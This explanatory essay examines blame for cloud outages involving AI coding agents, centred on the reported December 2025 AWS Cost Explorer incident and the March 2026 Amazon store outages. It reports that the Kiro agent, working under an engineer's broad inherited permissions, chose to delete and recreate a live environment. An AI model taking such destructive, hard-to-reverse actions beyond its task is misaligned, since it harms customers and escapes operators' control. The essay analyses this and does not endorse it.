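# Who is to blame when an AI coding agent is involved in a cloud outage: the agent or its human operators

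## How cloud outages are explained and what coding agents do

When an AI coding agent changes a live cloud system and the system fails, companies, employees and reporters often disagree about whether the agent or a person caused the failure. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an interruption in December 2025. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let the company's Kiro agent make changes and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit hit by at least two outages*. Amazon said the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

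### Production, roles and permissions

A cloud provider rents out servers, storage and databases, which its customers set up and remove with commands. Engineers usually keep production, the live system that customers use, separate from test copies of the service, where a mistake does little harm.

AWS also splits most of its services into a control plane and a data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines the control plane as the part that creates, configures and deletes resources, and the data plane as the part that performs the service's main function. For example, launching a virtual server is a control-plane action, while the running server belongs to the data plane. Control planes have more components, and AWS considers them statistically more likely to fail. It matters more for questions of blame that one short control-plane command can remove the servers on which a whole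 service runs.

Take an engineer who looks after the order-tracking page of an online shop. The page runs on an environment, meaning a group of servers plus a load balancer that spreads visitors among them. Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service for running such pages, has a command for starting afresh: AWS's *RebuildEnvironment* describes it as deleting and recreating all of an environment's resources and forcing a restart. Nothing about the command is exotic. AWS's *Rebuilding Elastic Beanstalk environments* presents it as a way to restore an environment that has become unusable. On a test copy, a rebuild makes one engineer wait. On production, customers lose the page until the new servers are up. (The example is an illustration and not a reconstruction of the December outage.)

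Whether the command goes through depends on the engineer's role, a named set of permissions in the cloud account. Several people can use the same role, which AWS's *IAM roles* calls "assumable by anyone who needs it". Programs can use roles too, and AWS gives any person or program using a role only that role's permissions. If the engineer's role does not allow a rebuild, the command fails with an error about insufficient privileges. If the role covers both the test copy and production, and the engineer enters the wrong identifier, AWS deletes the live servers. AWS checks whether the role permits the deletion, not whether the deletion is a good idea. A misconfigured role has the wrong permissions, typically because someone made them too broad.

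### What a coding agent does

A coding agent carries out software tasks by running commands and changing files or systems. It consists of a language model, which produces text, and a program, often called a harness, which acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's task, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a closing message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of commands before the model returns a closing message and control passes back to the user.

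Suppose the engineer tells such an agent that the order-tracking page has shown errors since last night and asks for a fix. The model generates a command to check the environment's status. The harness runs it and returns the result, which shows servers that no longer match their configuration. The model then generates a rebuild command, and the harness runs that too. The engineer chose only the goal. Saying that the agent "decided" to rebuild means at least that the model generated this command when it could have generated others, and that no person chose it.

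A tool that only suggests code may print the same rebuild command, but nothing happens until the engineer copies it and presses Enter. The phrase "AI-assisted change" obscures this difference because it can mean that an AI tool wrote code that a person later put into production, gave advice that a person followed, or took the action itself. The person's role in the outcome differs in each case.

Coding agents commonly run under the role of the operator, the person who starts them, and inherit that role's permissions instead of having their own. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says of the company's agent, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A permission check on the role therefore gives the same result whether the engineer typed the rebuild command or a model generated it. Separate identities for agents are new at AWS, which previewed them at its re:Invent conference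 a year after the Kiro incident, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2 December 2026).

Engineers can easily undo an agent's work on their own machines but may be unable to undo it elsewhere. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore it. Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems, including databases and deployments, which is where production systems run. Some teams also use agents at a scale where an operator cannot follow every command. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of AWS Emulator, which imitates AWS on a developer's own computer.

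### Peer review and approval prompts

Engineering teams protect production systems with peer review, which requires a second person to approve a change before it takes effect. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the December interruption. An approval prompt, where the agent pauses and asks its operator for consent, is a weaker check because the person who approves also set the task and wants it finished.

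Kiro's *Permissions* describes how an operator can allow an action once, deny it once, or make either answer permanent. A permanent "allow" applies to a pattern of commands, so an operator who approves one command can also be approving others like it. Without any such rules, Kiro reads project files and runs some harmless queries without asking, and prompts for nearly everything else. Under a setting named "Approve for me", a model approves the actions it classes as safe, blocks those it classes as unsafe and asks the operator about the rest. In August 2026, Kiro's *Autopilot* described a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without approval at each step, subject to any rules the user has set. Similarly, recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking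 the operator.

These settings date from 2026 and are not evidence of what the engineers in the Kiro case saw. But they show that "a human approved it" can mean that someone read the command and agreed to it, approved a matching pattern weeks earlier, or clicked through without looking, which critics call rubber-stamp approval.

### Postmortems and contributing factors

After an outage, engineers write a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping large systems running, lists events that commonly trigger one, including data loss of any kind and downtime beyond a set threshold. The chapter also requires postmortems to be blameless. Writers identify the contributing causes "without indicting any individual or team" and assume that everyone involved meant well and acted correctly on the information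 they had.

People who fear punishment keep quiet about problems, which then go unrepaired. Google took the practice of not blaming individuals from healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill, and it has also rewarded candour. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. He received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause.

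Blameless postmortems are written on the assumption that everyone acted well, because this encourages people to give honest accounts. The assumption would be made even if somebody had been reckless, so a blameless postmortem doesn't show that nobody was at fault. The reason for it also applies poorly to agents. Engineers may keep quiet after an outage if they have seen a colleague named, but naming an agent is unlikely to frighten anyone except perhaps the company that sells it.

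Amazon's version is the Correction of Error (COE). AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* says the process is not for assigning blame or punishing employees, and that the person who knows most about an event often has the most to lose from its outcome. The people writing a COE measure the harm to customers, set out a timeline from the first trigger, and explain any gap in it of more than 10 to 15 minutes. They then ask "why" repeatedly, about five times. In AWS's own example, a problem arose from an action that went wrong because of a typo. The typo got through because nothing validated the input, nothing validated it because the process did not require validation, and the process did not require it because the command shell lacked the feature. If the writers arrive at "human error", they must ask why the error was possible. By that standard, "user error" is an early answer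 that needs further explanation, though Amazon's public answer in the Kiro dispute did go further and name a misconfigured role.

Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software failures, finds even this too narrow. In Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), he argues that large systems always contain countless undetected defects, even when they run well, so defects alone are not enough to cause an outage. Mistakes alone are not enough either, since people make them every day and outages are less frequent. An explanation has to show how several ordinary conditions combined, and some of them, such as a workaround that staff adopted to get their jobs done, are not errors. Hochstein adds that new constraints can lead people to adopt new and dangerous workarounds.

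The argument correctly shows that an error alone is not enough to cause an outage, but the error may still have been a but-for cause, meaning that the outage would not have happened without it. Most outages have several such causes, which engineers call contributing factors because each offers a place to intervene. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* also uses the term, and advises teams to communicate the factors "as appropriate, tailored to target audiences". Reporters are instead under pressure to name one cause, because they have a single headline and readers who want to know whose fault the outage was.

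### The S3 outage of February 2017

An outage that predates coding agents shows both habits. On 28 February 2017, the Simple Storage Service (S3), where many companies keep their files, failed in AWS's Northern Virginia region and took down products such as Slack and Trello. King (2017) wrote in Fortune, "A typo will do the trick". Constellation Research's *Down Report* put "human error" in its headline and gave manual error as the root cause.

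AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* confirms the typo. Staff were investigating a slow billing system. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorised team member following an established playbook ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more than intended. Those servers supported two other subsystems: an index that records where every stored object is, and a placement system that allocates space for new ones. Both needed a full restart. AWS had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, S3 had grown enormously in the meantime, and the restart took longer than expected. Service returned to normal at 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command. King's article gives the same two times but calls the span "nearly six-hour". For the first two hours, AWS could not update its public status page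 because the console for editing it depended on S3.

Several of these conditions pass the but-for test. The outage would not have happened if the input had been correct, or if the tool had blocked the removal of capacity a subsystem needed. AWS wrote that the tool "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", then changed it to remove capacity more slowly and never take a subsystem below its minimum. It also began checking its other tools for similar safeguards and brought forward work to divide the index into smaller parts that recover faster. None of the changes it announced concerned the engineer, whom it did not name. The incorrect input reported in the headlines was a real cause, but it was the one AWS could do least about.

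### Cause, blame and repair

Arguments about outages conflate three questions: what caused the outage, who is morally responsible for it, and who must pay for the damage or repair the system. The answers can involve different people. The causes of the 2017 outage included a wrong input, a permissive tool and years without a restart. Moral responsibility is harder to assign. The engineer had authority to run the command and was following the playbook, so was at worst briefly careless. Whoever left a powerful tool without a lower limit may have had more time to think. AWS had to make the repairs. In a COE, each action item must name a person responsible for completing it, who need not have had any part in the outage.

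Vendors' warnings to users often blur the differences between causing an outage, being morally to blame for it and having to pay for it. Kiro's *Security considerations* tells users not to switch off confirmation prompts in production, then adds, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." This would be an odd claim about causes, because the same page warns that Kiro may interpret requests in unexpected ways. Whether users are morally responsible is open to argument, and whether they have to pay depends on contracts and law.

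A coding agent can be one of the causes of an outage. If the model had requested a status report instead of a rebuild, the order-tracking page would have stayed up. But an agent has no money to compensate customers, and disciplining it would make no sense. So even when "the agent did it" is true, the questions of who is to blame and who should repair the harm are about people and companies: the operator, whoever set the role's permissions, the managers who encouraged the agent's use, and the vendor. The operator is closest to the event and easiest to name, which is why people in these disputes so often use "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had limited control over.

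## The December 2025 AWS outage: two accounts of one event

The Financial Times published its account of the Kiro outage about two months after the event, and Amazon answered within a day. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* dates the newspaper's report to late on Thursday, 19 February 2026, and PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that AWS replied to Reuters the same day. Reuters dated the report to Friday, probably because a late evening in the United States is already the next day in London. In its public rebuttal on Friday, Amazon complained of reporting from "yesterday", so 19 February is the more likely date.

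The newspaper's account comes from four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Amazon's comes from its press office. Neither has published a document from the time of the outage, so outsiders can only compare the two sets of statements.

### What the employees described

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives the fullest summary of the newspaper's account. In that account, a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to delete and recreate the environment. The exact day is not public, but *Incident 1442* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, uses 15 December as an approximate date.

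The system was Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they spend and on what. A finance team in the affected region might have been unable to look up its cloud costs that day, but an online shop hosted there would have stayed open.

Employees also described the conditions that let the change through. The company's AI tools inherited their operator's permissions, as Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* also reports. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, though AWS would normally have required it. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". The same employee described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

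That last remark is mainly a criticism of people. If the outages were foreseeable, somebody could have narrowed the agent's permissions or insisted on a second approval. Amazon had meanwhile been pushing staff to use Kiro, with a goal of 80 percent weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. So even in the employees' version, in which Kiro chose a destructive fix, people bear plenty of responsibility, and much of it belongs to those above the engineer who was using Kiro.

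### Amazon's reply, claim by claim

Amazon gave its response to the Financial Times before the story was published, repeated it in emails to other reporters, and then posted it on its own website. GeekWire pointed out that the post mostly restated a defence already in the newspaper's story.

Amazon's central claim is that user error caused the outage, and it has worded this in at least three ways. In the post, Amazon wrote that the issue "stemmed from a misconfigured role". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". In an interview for a column reproduced as longform.social's *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a spokesperson said the engineer "was confused" about those permissions and believed they were narrower than they were.

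These are different mistakes, and different people may have made them, since the person who configures a role often isn't the engineer who later uses it. Suppose an administrator accidentally gave a role access to production, and an engineer then used it, believing it reached only a test copy. The administrator's error would matter more than the engineer's mistaken belief, and calling it "user error" would direct attention to the wrong person. Amazon has not said who set up the role or who expected it to be narrower.

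It is also unclear how the misconfigured role relates to the missing second approval. The role may have let the engineer skip a review that AWS required of everyone else, in which case AWS had a sound rule and a faulty setting. Or engineers may have been routinely allowed to work without a second approval, which is closer to what the employees described. In that case, AWS lacked a rule where it needed one, and it is much harder to blame the outage on a user.

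Amazon's claims about scale are easier to accept. The company said the event affected one service and did not affect computing, storage, databases or AI services. A spokesperson told Reuters (Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh) that it had interrupted a single cost-management feature, "not AWS generally". Amazon was fair to stress this, because a 15-hour AWS outage had disrupted Snapchat and Venmo four months before the statement. The newspaper's sources did not contradict Amazon on scale, and they also called the outages small.

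Some details are still open to argument. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes a statement in which AWS placed the event in one of its two regions in mainland China. In the post on its website, Amazon instead described this as one of 39 regions worldwide, which is equally true but sounds smaller. Corey Quinn (2026) objected in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer had failed for an entire partition, the separate group of regions that AWS runs in mainland China. If Quinn is right, customers in both Chinese regions lost the service. Amazon also called the interruption "brief" without giving a length, and did not dispute the figure of 13 hours in its statements.

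Amazon also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, which is believable for a tool that many customers open only occasionally. The lack of inquiries is evidence that the harm was slight, but it is irrelevant to who or what caused the interruption.

The company also said that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". CRN took this to mean that the AI had not bypassed the engineers. But AWS said in the same statement that users configure which actions Kiro can take, so the default may not have been in effect. The senior employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests that the engineer had given permission in advance, though one phrase from an anonymous source isn't enough to confirm this.

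The columnist asked AWS what Kiro had requested and how the engineer had replied, but AWS would not clarify. The columnist guessed that Kiro had offered to clean up the environment and make it faster, and that the engineer had said yes. There is no evidence for this exchange. A better clue is the column's paraphrase of the spokesperson, which attributes the user error to the engineer's misunderstanding of their permissions and "not the approved system request". Read literally, this means that the engineer approved something. But the wording is the columnist's, and it does not establish what the engineer saw.

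Finally, Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same issue. In saying so, it conceded that Kiro was involved. Amazon also told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. Without a count of changes and failures for each kind of tool, outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon had looked for such evidence.

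### The deletion Amazon did not address

Amazon's rebuttal does not mention the most striking claim in the newspaper's report, that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. TechTarget observed that the company "neither confirmed nor denied" it. The omission is odd because the post was written to correct inaccuracies and disputed both the cause and the existence of a second AWS event. Denying the deletion would have been the strongest correction, so the silence is some evidence that the report was right. It is only limited evidence, because a press office may prefer not to repeat a damaging phrase.

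The longform.social column goes further, opening with the claim that AWS has confirmed for the first time that one of its AI systems deleted and recreated an environment. None of the AWS statements it quotes confirms this, and the columnist later complains that the company failed to confirm it. The deletion is best described as reported by the newspaper's sources and not contested by Amazon.

It also fits Amazon's own explanation. An overly broad role explains why AWS's permission check let a destructive command through, but not why anyone or anything issued the command. According to the employees, Kiro generated it while working on a problem the engineers had handed over. The two accounts largely answer different questions, and both can be true. They conflict when Amazon concludes from the misconfigured role that the cause was "not AI". That doesn't follow, because the agent's choice could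 also have been a cause.

A more detailed but less trustworthy version of the event also circulates. LowEndBox's *The New Reality* quotes it from a column in The Register, pieced together from Reddit posts, other comments and Amazon's rebuttal. In this version, Kiro used CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds groups of resources from a template, to tear down and replace an environment while the user was mistakenly working in production. Quinn, who had covered the case for The Register, repeated the CloudFormation detail as fact a month later. That detail is plausible because CloudFormation often replaces resources this way, but neither Amazon nor the newspaper's sources are known to have mentioned it. The user's supposed mistake, working in the wrong environment, also isn't quite the one Amazon described.

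Automated catalogues of AI incidents have added errors. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry with a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized". Neither side has claimed that. The employees said the engineers allowed the changes, and Amazon said the role permitted more than it should have. The AI Incident Database describes both accounts, but a machine-made classification further down the page names AI as the main cause. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* errs in Amazon's favour by attributing the company's user-error explanation to the Financial Times.

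Four missing pieces of information would do most to settle the case:

- The task. "Resolve an issue" is the only public description of what the engineers wanted. If they had asked for a rebuild, Kiro carried out an instruction. If they had asked for a small repair, the agent chose a drastic way of making it.
- The role's contents. These would show whether it reached production by accident, and whether a correct role would have blocked the deletion.
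- Any approval prompt. Its wording, and the time the engineer took to answer, would show whether a person knowingly accepted the deletion.
- The internal postmortem. Amazon wrote one, according to the Financial Times, and TechRadar reports that the company never shared it publicly.

It was normal for Amazon to keep the postmortem private. The Stack counted roughly one full public postmortem a year from AWS, and a failure of Cost Explorer in one region would rarely get one. But Amazon publicly disputed the cause, and it could have released the few lines that would have supported its side. The postmortem might also explain why the recovery took 13 hours, which neither account does.

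Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to the same customers who read about the outage, and GeekWire noted that AI takes up much of the $200 billion the company planned to invest in 2026. Quinn could not recall AWS previously demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. The employees spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot judge how close they were to the event or whether they had a grievance about the tools. None of this shows that either side was wrong about December, but it is a reason to give more weight to the points on which they agree: engineers were using Kiro, Cost Explorer went down, and the permissions involved were broader than they should have been.

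### The second incident

The Financial Times reported that a second disruption in recent months had involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Multiple employees confirmed this, and the newspaper said the engineers had not needed a second approval in this case either. Amazon's statements about this incident changed over about a day.

In its first answer to the newspaper, Amazon treated both incidents as real. "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error," it said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. It added that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its 20 February post, Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire reported on the post, an AWS spokesperson told the site that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

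That last explanation makes the statements consistent. If an engineer in another division used Q Developer and broke one of that division's systems, Amazon could truthfully call it user error, say that no customer-facing AWS service suffered, and deny that the event affected AWS. "Entirely false" would then mean that the newspaper had attributed a real incident to the wrong part of the company.

Someone who read only the post could easily have concluded that there was no second incident. TechTarget summarised Amazon as saying there had been just one outage. The first answer was also strange if the event lay outside AWS, because saying so would have been simpler and stronger than saying that no *customer-facing* AWS service was affected. That wording suggests an internal AWS system. AWS also said in its emailed statement to The Decoder that it had added safeguards "following these events",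 in the plural, after describing only the Cost Explorer interruption. The plural may be a slip, or left over from a draft that covered both events.

What the newspaper's sources said is still hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's correction. The senior employee who said "we've already seen at least two production outages" worked for AWS, although "we" could have meant Amazon as a whole. Amazon has not named the division, the system or the date, so nobody outside the company can check where the incident took place.

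The location matters much less for the question of blame than for AWS's reputation for reliability, though if the spokesperson was right, the newspaper made a real mistake. In its correction, Amazon did not withdraw its earlier acknowledgement of a second incident or deny that Q Developer was in use. If engineers left an agent to work alone and it broke something, that would support the employees' complaint equally well whether it happened in the retail business or in AWS.

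### The safeguards and later statements

After the December outage, AWS introduced what it called numerous safeguards, but in its own statements it has named only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Financial Times also reported staff training. The Decoder argued that these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, since a company that blames a user would have less reason to change its procedures. That inference is weak, because Amazon's Correction of Error process should produce new safeguards whether a user or an agent made the mistake.

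The choice of safeguard shows that AWS had not previously required peer review for all production access. This supports one of the employees' main points, the absence of a second approval. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. By that standard, AWS's controls on production access were already too loose before anyone started Kiro.

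How much the new rule helps depends on details that AWS has not given. The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule covers access for an agent. It is also unclear what the peer reviews. A peer who had to approve each change would have had a chance to question a deletion, but one who approves only an engineer's access may never see the commands an agent runs with it. Quinn also objected that peer review needs experienced people with time to do it, and that Amazon had been laying off thousands of employees.

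In March 2026, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, while disputing a separate Financial Times report, on outages in its online store. The denial is compatible with the peer-review rule announced in February if that rule applies to everyone who accesses production, whatever tool they use. Such a rule would fit Amazon's position that the tool was incidental. It would also mean that an agent's changes get no more scrutiny than a person's, although an agent can produce them much faster.

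The two accounts have hardly changed since. When Fortune (2026) returned to the subject in mid-March, it could still only report the newspaper's account of Kiro alongside Amazon's attribution of the outage to user error. The most relevant later development is AWS's preview of separate identities for agents in December 2026, which KBY Technologies reported. These identities could end the arrangement the employees had described, because AWS could then refuse an agent a deletion that it would allow the engineer to make. It is unclear whether the Kiro outage influenced AWS's decision to offer them.

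## The March 2026 Amazon store outages and the edited memo

Less than three weeks after Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error, it disputed another Financial Times report, about its shopping site. The newspaper had obtained a document in which Amazon staff linked a series of outages to AI. The dispute was mostly about what it means for AI to be involved in an outage.

### The outages of 2 and 5 March

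Amazon's store had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). News reports give details of only two, largely from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised.

On 2 March, shoppers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. Amazon's staff counted about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across its marketplaces worldwide. They identified Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, as part of the trigger.

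The failure on 5 March was much easier to notice. Transport Topics' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers* reports that complaints on Downdetector, which collects outage reports from users, jumped at about 2 p.m. New York time. Product listings and checkout pages produced errors. The disruption lasted six hours, and more than 22,000 people reported problems, according to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026). AWS was an obvious possible cause because it was repairing data centres in the Gulf that drone strikes had damaged, but Amazon said AWS was working normally.

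Amazon lost 6.3 million orders on 5 March, more than 50 times as many as on 2 March. It told the public that "a software code deployment" was responsible. According to the internal documents, someone had deployed a change to production without using the formal process for documenting and approving it.

The published figures connect AI only to the smaller outage, but several accounts don't separate the two. Roytburg's headline says the website crashed because of advice an AI agent took from an old wiki, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes the six-hour failure and the bad advice as parts of one event. Amazon hasn't said which incident involved the advice. But it says that only one incident involved AI tools, and its staff named Q in connection with 2 March, so the advice was probably part of that incident. If so, the outage most shoppers noticed happened because somebody skipped an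 approval process, and no published evidence connects it to AI.

### The edited memo

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's technology, put the outages on the agenda of a meeting on Tuesday, 10 March. News reports called the meeting mandatory, while Amazon called it a regular weekly review. Both may be accurate, since Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* reports that attendance was usually optional but that Treadwell asked staff to come to this one.

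In the first version of a briefing document, Amazon staff described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure spread widely. They listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes the document as also citing new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". This is a criticism of Amazon more than of any tool or engineer, because the company had let staff use the tools before settling how to use them safely.

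Someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg credits this to the Financial Times, which had viewed both versions. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits it to CNBC and adds that both outlets had seen documents with the original wording. Neither article reports who made the edit or why.

The deletion alone doesn't show whether the edit was innocent. Teams revise documents before meetings, and a colleague may have checked the incidents and found little evidence of an AI trend. But Amazon had also spent part of February denying that AI caused outages, so someone may have removed the phrase in case the document leaked. It would help to know whether the editor also changed the list of incidents or only the words describing them.

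Whatever the reason for the edit, at least one person preparing the meeting had thought AI-assisted changes important enough to raise with the store's technology leaders. After the Kiro story, Amazon had claimed to have seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents were more common with AI tools, according to The Register, as quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. The two positions are in tension but don't contradict each other. If engineers use AI for most of their changes, AI will be involved in many incidents even if it makes none of them more likely.

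### Amazon's correction and the newspaper's

Amazon replied on 11 March in a post that Quinn noted was its second in three weeks with "Correcting the Financial Times report" in the title. Amazon wrote that the outages were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools "in any way". In that outage, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI". It blamed user error and said its systems had let the error do more damage than it should have.

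Amazon's admission about its systems makes this a fuller explanation than "user error" alone, but "unrelated to AI" is much harder to accept. The engineer would presumably not have made the mistake if the tool had given correct advice, so on Amazon's own account the advice was a but-for cause. Quinn made a similar objection, writing that the explanation was "not the defense Amazon thinks it is".

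An engineer who read the wiki directly might have avoided the mistake, though Amazon could argue otherwise. Amazon wrote that the tool *inferred* the advice, which suggests that the page did not state it outright, and an engineer might have noticed how old the page was. The outdated page was also a but-for cause, and the person who should have updated it may never have heard of the outage.

Roytburg quotes Amazon as blaming advice that "an agent" inferred, but the wording in Amazon's post is "an AI tool". Amazon may have reworded the post or given reporters a slightly different statement. "Agent" suggests software that could itself have changed the site, but in both versions a person read the advice and acted on it.

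Amazon also wrote that the Financial Times had "corrected some of its initial assertions". Amazon didn't specify which, and neither did Roytburg or Quinn. The most likely one is the suggestion that AI-written code had caused several outages, because that is the only claim Amazon's post attributes directly to the newspaper's initial report. Amazon attributed the other errors it listed, about AWS and new approval rules, to "some reports".

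The newspaper's account of the memo still seems credible. A week after Amazon's post, which does not mention the memo, Nolan was still reporting that the Financial Times and CNBC had seen the original wording. So even if the newspaper withdrew a claim about AI-written code, there is still evidence that staff had named AI-assisted changes as a factor.

### Four kinds of AI involvement

Amazon denied that "AI-written code" was involved, but its staff had written about "Gen-AI assisted changes". That broader phrase can also cover actions an agent took itself, as Kiro reportedly did in December, and changes a person made on an AI tool's advice.

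AI can contribute in a fourth way, by raising the volume of changes. When engineers produce more code, reviewers have less time for each change and can miss a fault, even in code written entirely by a person.

Whether each side's statements are true depends on whether they refer to action, code, advice or volume.

| Statement | Where it holds | Where it fails or lacks support |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, in the first memo: "Gen-AI assisted changes" were a factor in a trend | Advice, in one known case | Code, at least for the March outages, if Amazon's denial is right |
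| Amazon: only one incident involved AI tools "in any way" | Action, code and advice, if Amazon's review was accurate | Volume, which can contribute to an outage in which nobody used an AI tool |
| Amazon: no incident involved AI-written code | Code, if Amazon's review was accurate | It does not address action, advice or volume |
| Amazon: the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" | Action and code | Advice |
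| Press reports: AI-written code caused several outages | None of the four | Code, because Amazon denies it and no published document supports it |

Amazon's "only one" refers to outages in a single week, whereas the memo described a trend over several months. Amazon's count therefore doesn't rule out other incidents in the autumn and winter. The earlier failure involving Amazon Q Developer, which a spokesperson had said happened outside AWS, could be among them, though nobody has said so publicly.

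Volume is the hardest of the four to confirm or rule out. NDTV reports that Amazon's engineers were shipping more code with AI and that this had caused problems in traditional software reviews. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that producing code faster can disrupt how companies check and deploy it.

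There is also some evidence that AI takes up the time of the people best able to catch mistakes. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, in which nearly 30 percent of senior engineers said that fixing AI output consumed most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17 percent of junior developers. The survey relied on engineers' own accounts of their time, did not count outages, and was not specific to Amazon.

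A postmortem of one outage would rarely show whether the volume of code changes contributed to it. Its timeline normally starts with the faulty change and leaves out how many other changes the reviewer had to read that day. To find out, Amazon would have to compare review times and failure rates before and after its engineers adopted the tools. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that reviews code, told Nolan that a rise in output is easy to measure but its consequences are not. So even if an honest review of every March outage found that AI was involved in only one, AI could still have increased the number of outages.

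Who can reasonably be blamed also depends on how the AI was involved. An engineer who follows an AI's bad advice had a chance to check it, but an operator whose agent acts without asking may not have. If the problem is the volume of code, a reviewer who missed a fault may have done as well as anyone could in the time available. The blame would then belong mainly to the managers who decided how much code to ship and how many people would check it.

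### The 90-day reset and the disputed sign-off rule

Treadwell also announced what he called "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the store. According to the Business Insider report that NDTV summarised, the measures formed a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review their work before making any coding change, use an internal tool for documentation and approval, and use an automated system that applied Amazon's central reliability rules.

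These measures fit the March failures. Somebody bypassed the documentation and approval process on 5 March, and the reset made that process compulsory for critical systems. On 2 March, a second reviewer might have questioned the advice the engineer followed, although a reviewer who consulted the same outdated wiki could have agreed with it.

Treadwell also promised more durable safeguards, both "deterministic and agentic". Deterministic safeguards apply fixed rules and give the same result every time, while agentic ones use AI. Amazon therefore planned to use AI to help prevent further outages, which would make little sense if its leaders thought the AI tools were the main problem.

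The reset reportedly applied to changes regardless of how engineers had produced them. The Financial Times described a different rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder presented this as a new requirement, and Wharton later repeated it as fact. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also rejected the senior sign-off claim in its response to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

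One possible explanation is that the sign-off rule was a proposal. According to Rogelberg's account of Treadwell's email, Amazon planned to introduce the rule at the meeting, so managers could have dropped or changed it afterwards. Another is that somebody described the two-reviewer requirement loosely. Amazon's denial deserves some weight, because thousands of its engineers would know if it were untrue. Still, without the full email or the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether senior sign-off was ever in force.

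The denial is consistent with both the two-reviewer rule and AWS's peer-review rule, because neither applies only to engineers who use AI. Roytburg concluded that AI-assisted changes now got more scrutiny. This is correct for the 335 systems, where changes made without AI also got more scrutiny.

A sign-off rule just for AI-assisted changes would have been hard to apply. If it covered only AI-written code, it would have missed the one incident that Amazon says involved an AI tool, because in that case a person acted on the tool's bad advice. If it covered advice too, engineers would have had to report every question they had asked an AI assistant before making a change. Requiring two reviewers for every change to a critical system avoids having to decide which changes are AI-assisted.

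## What logs and records can show about who acted

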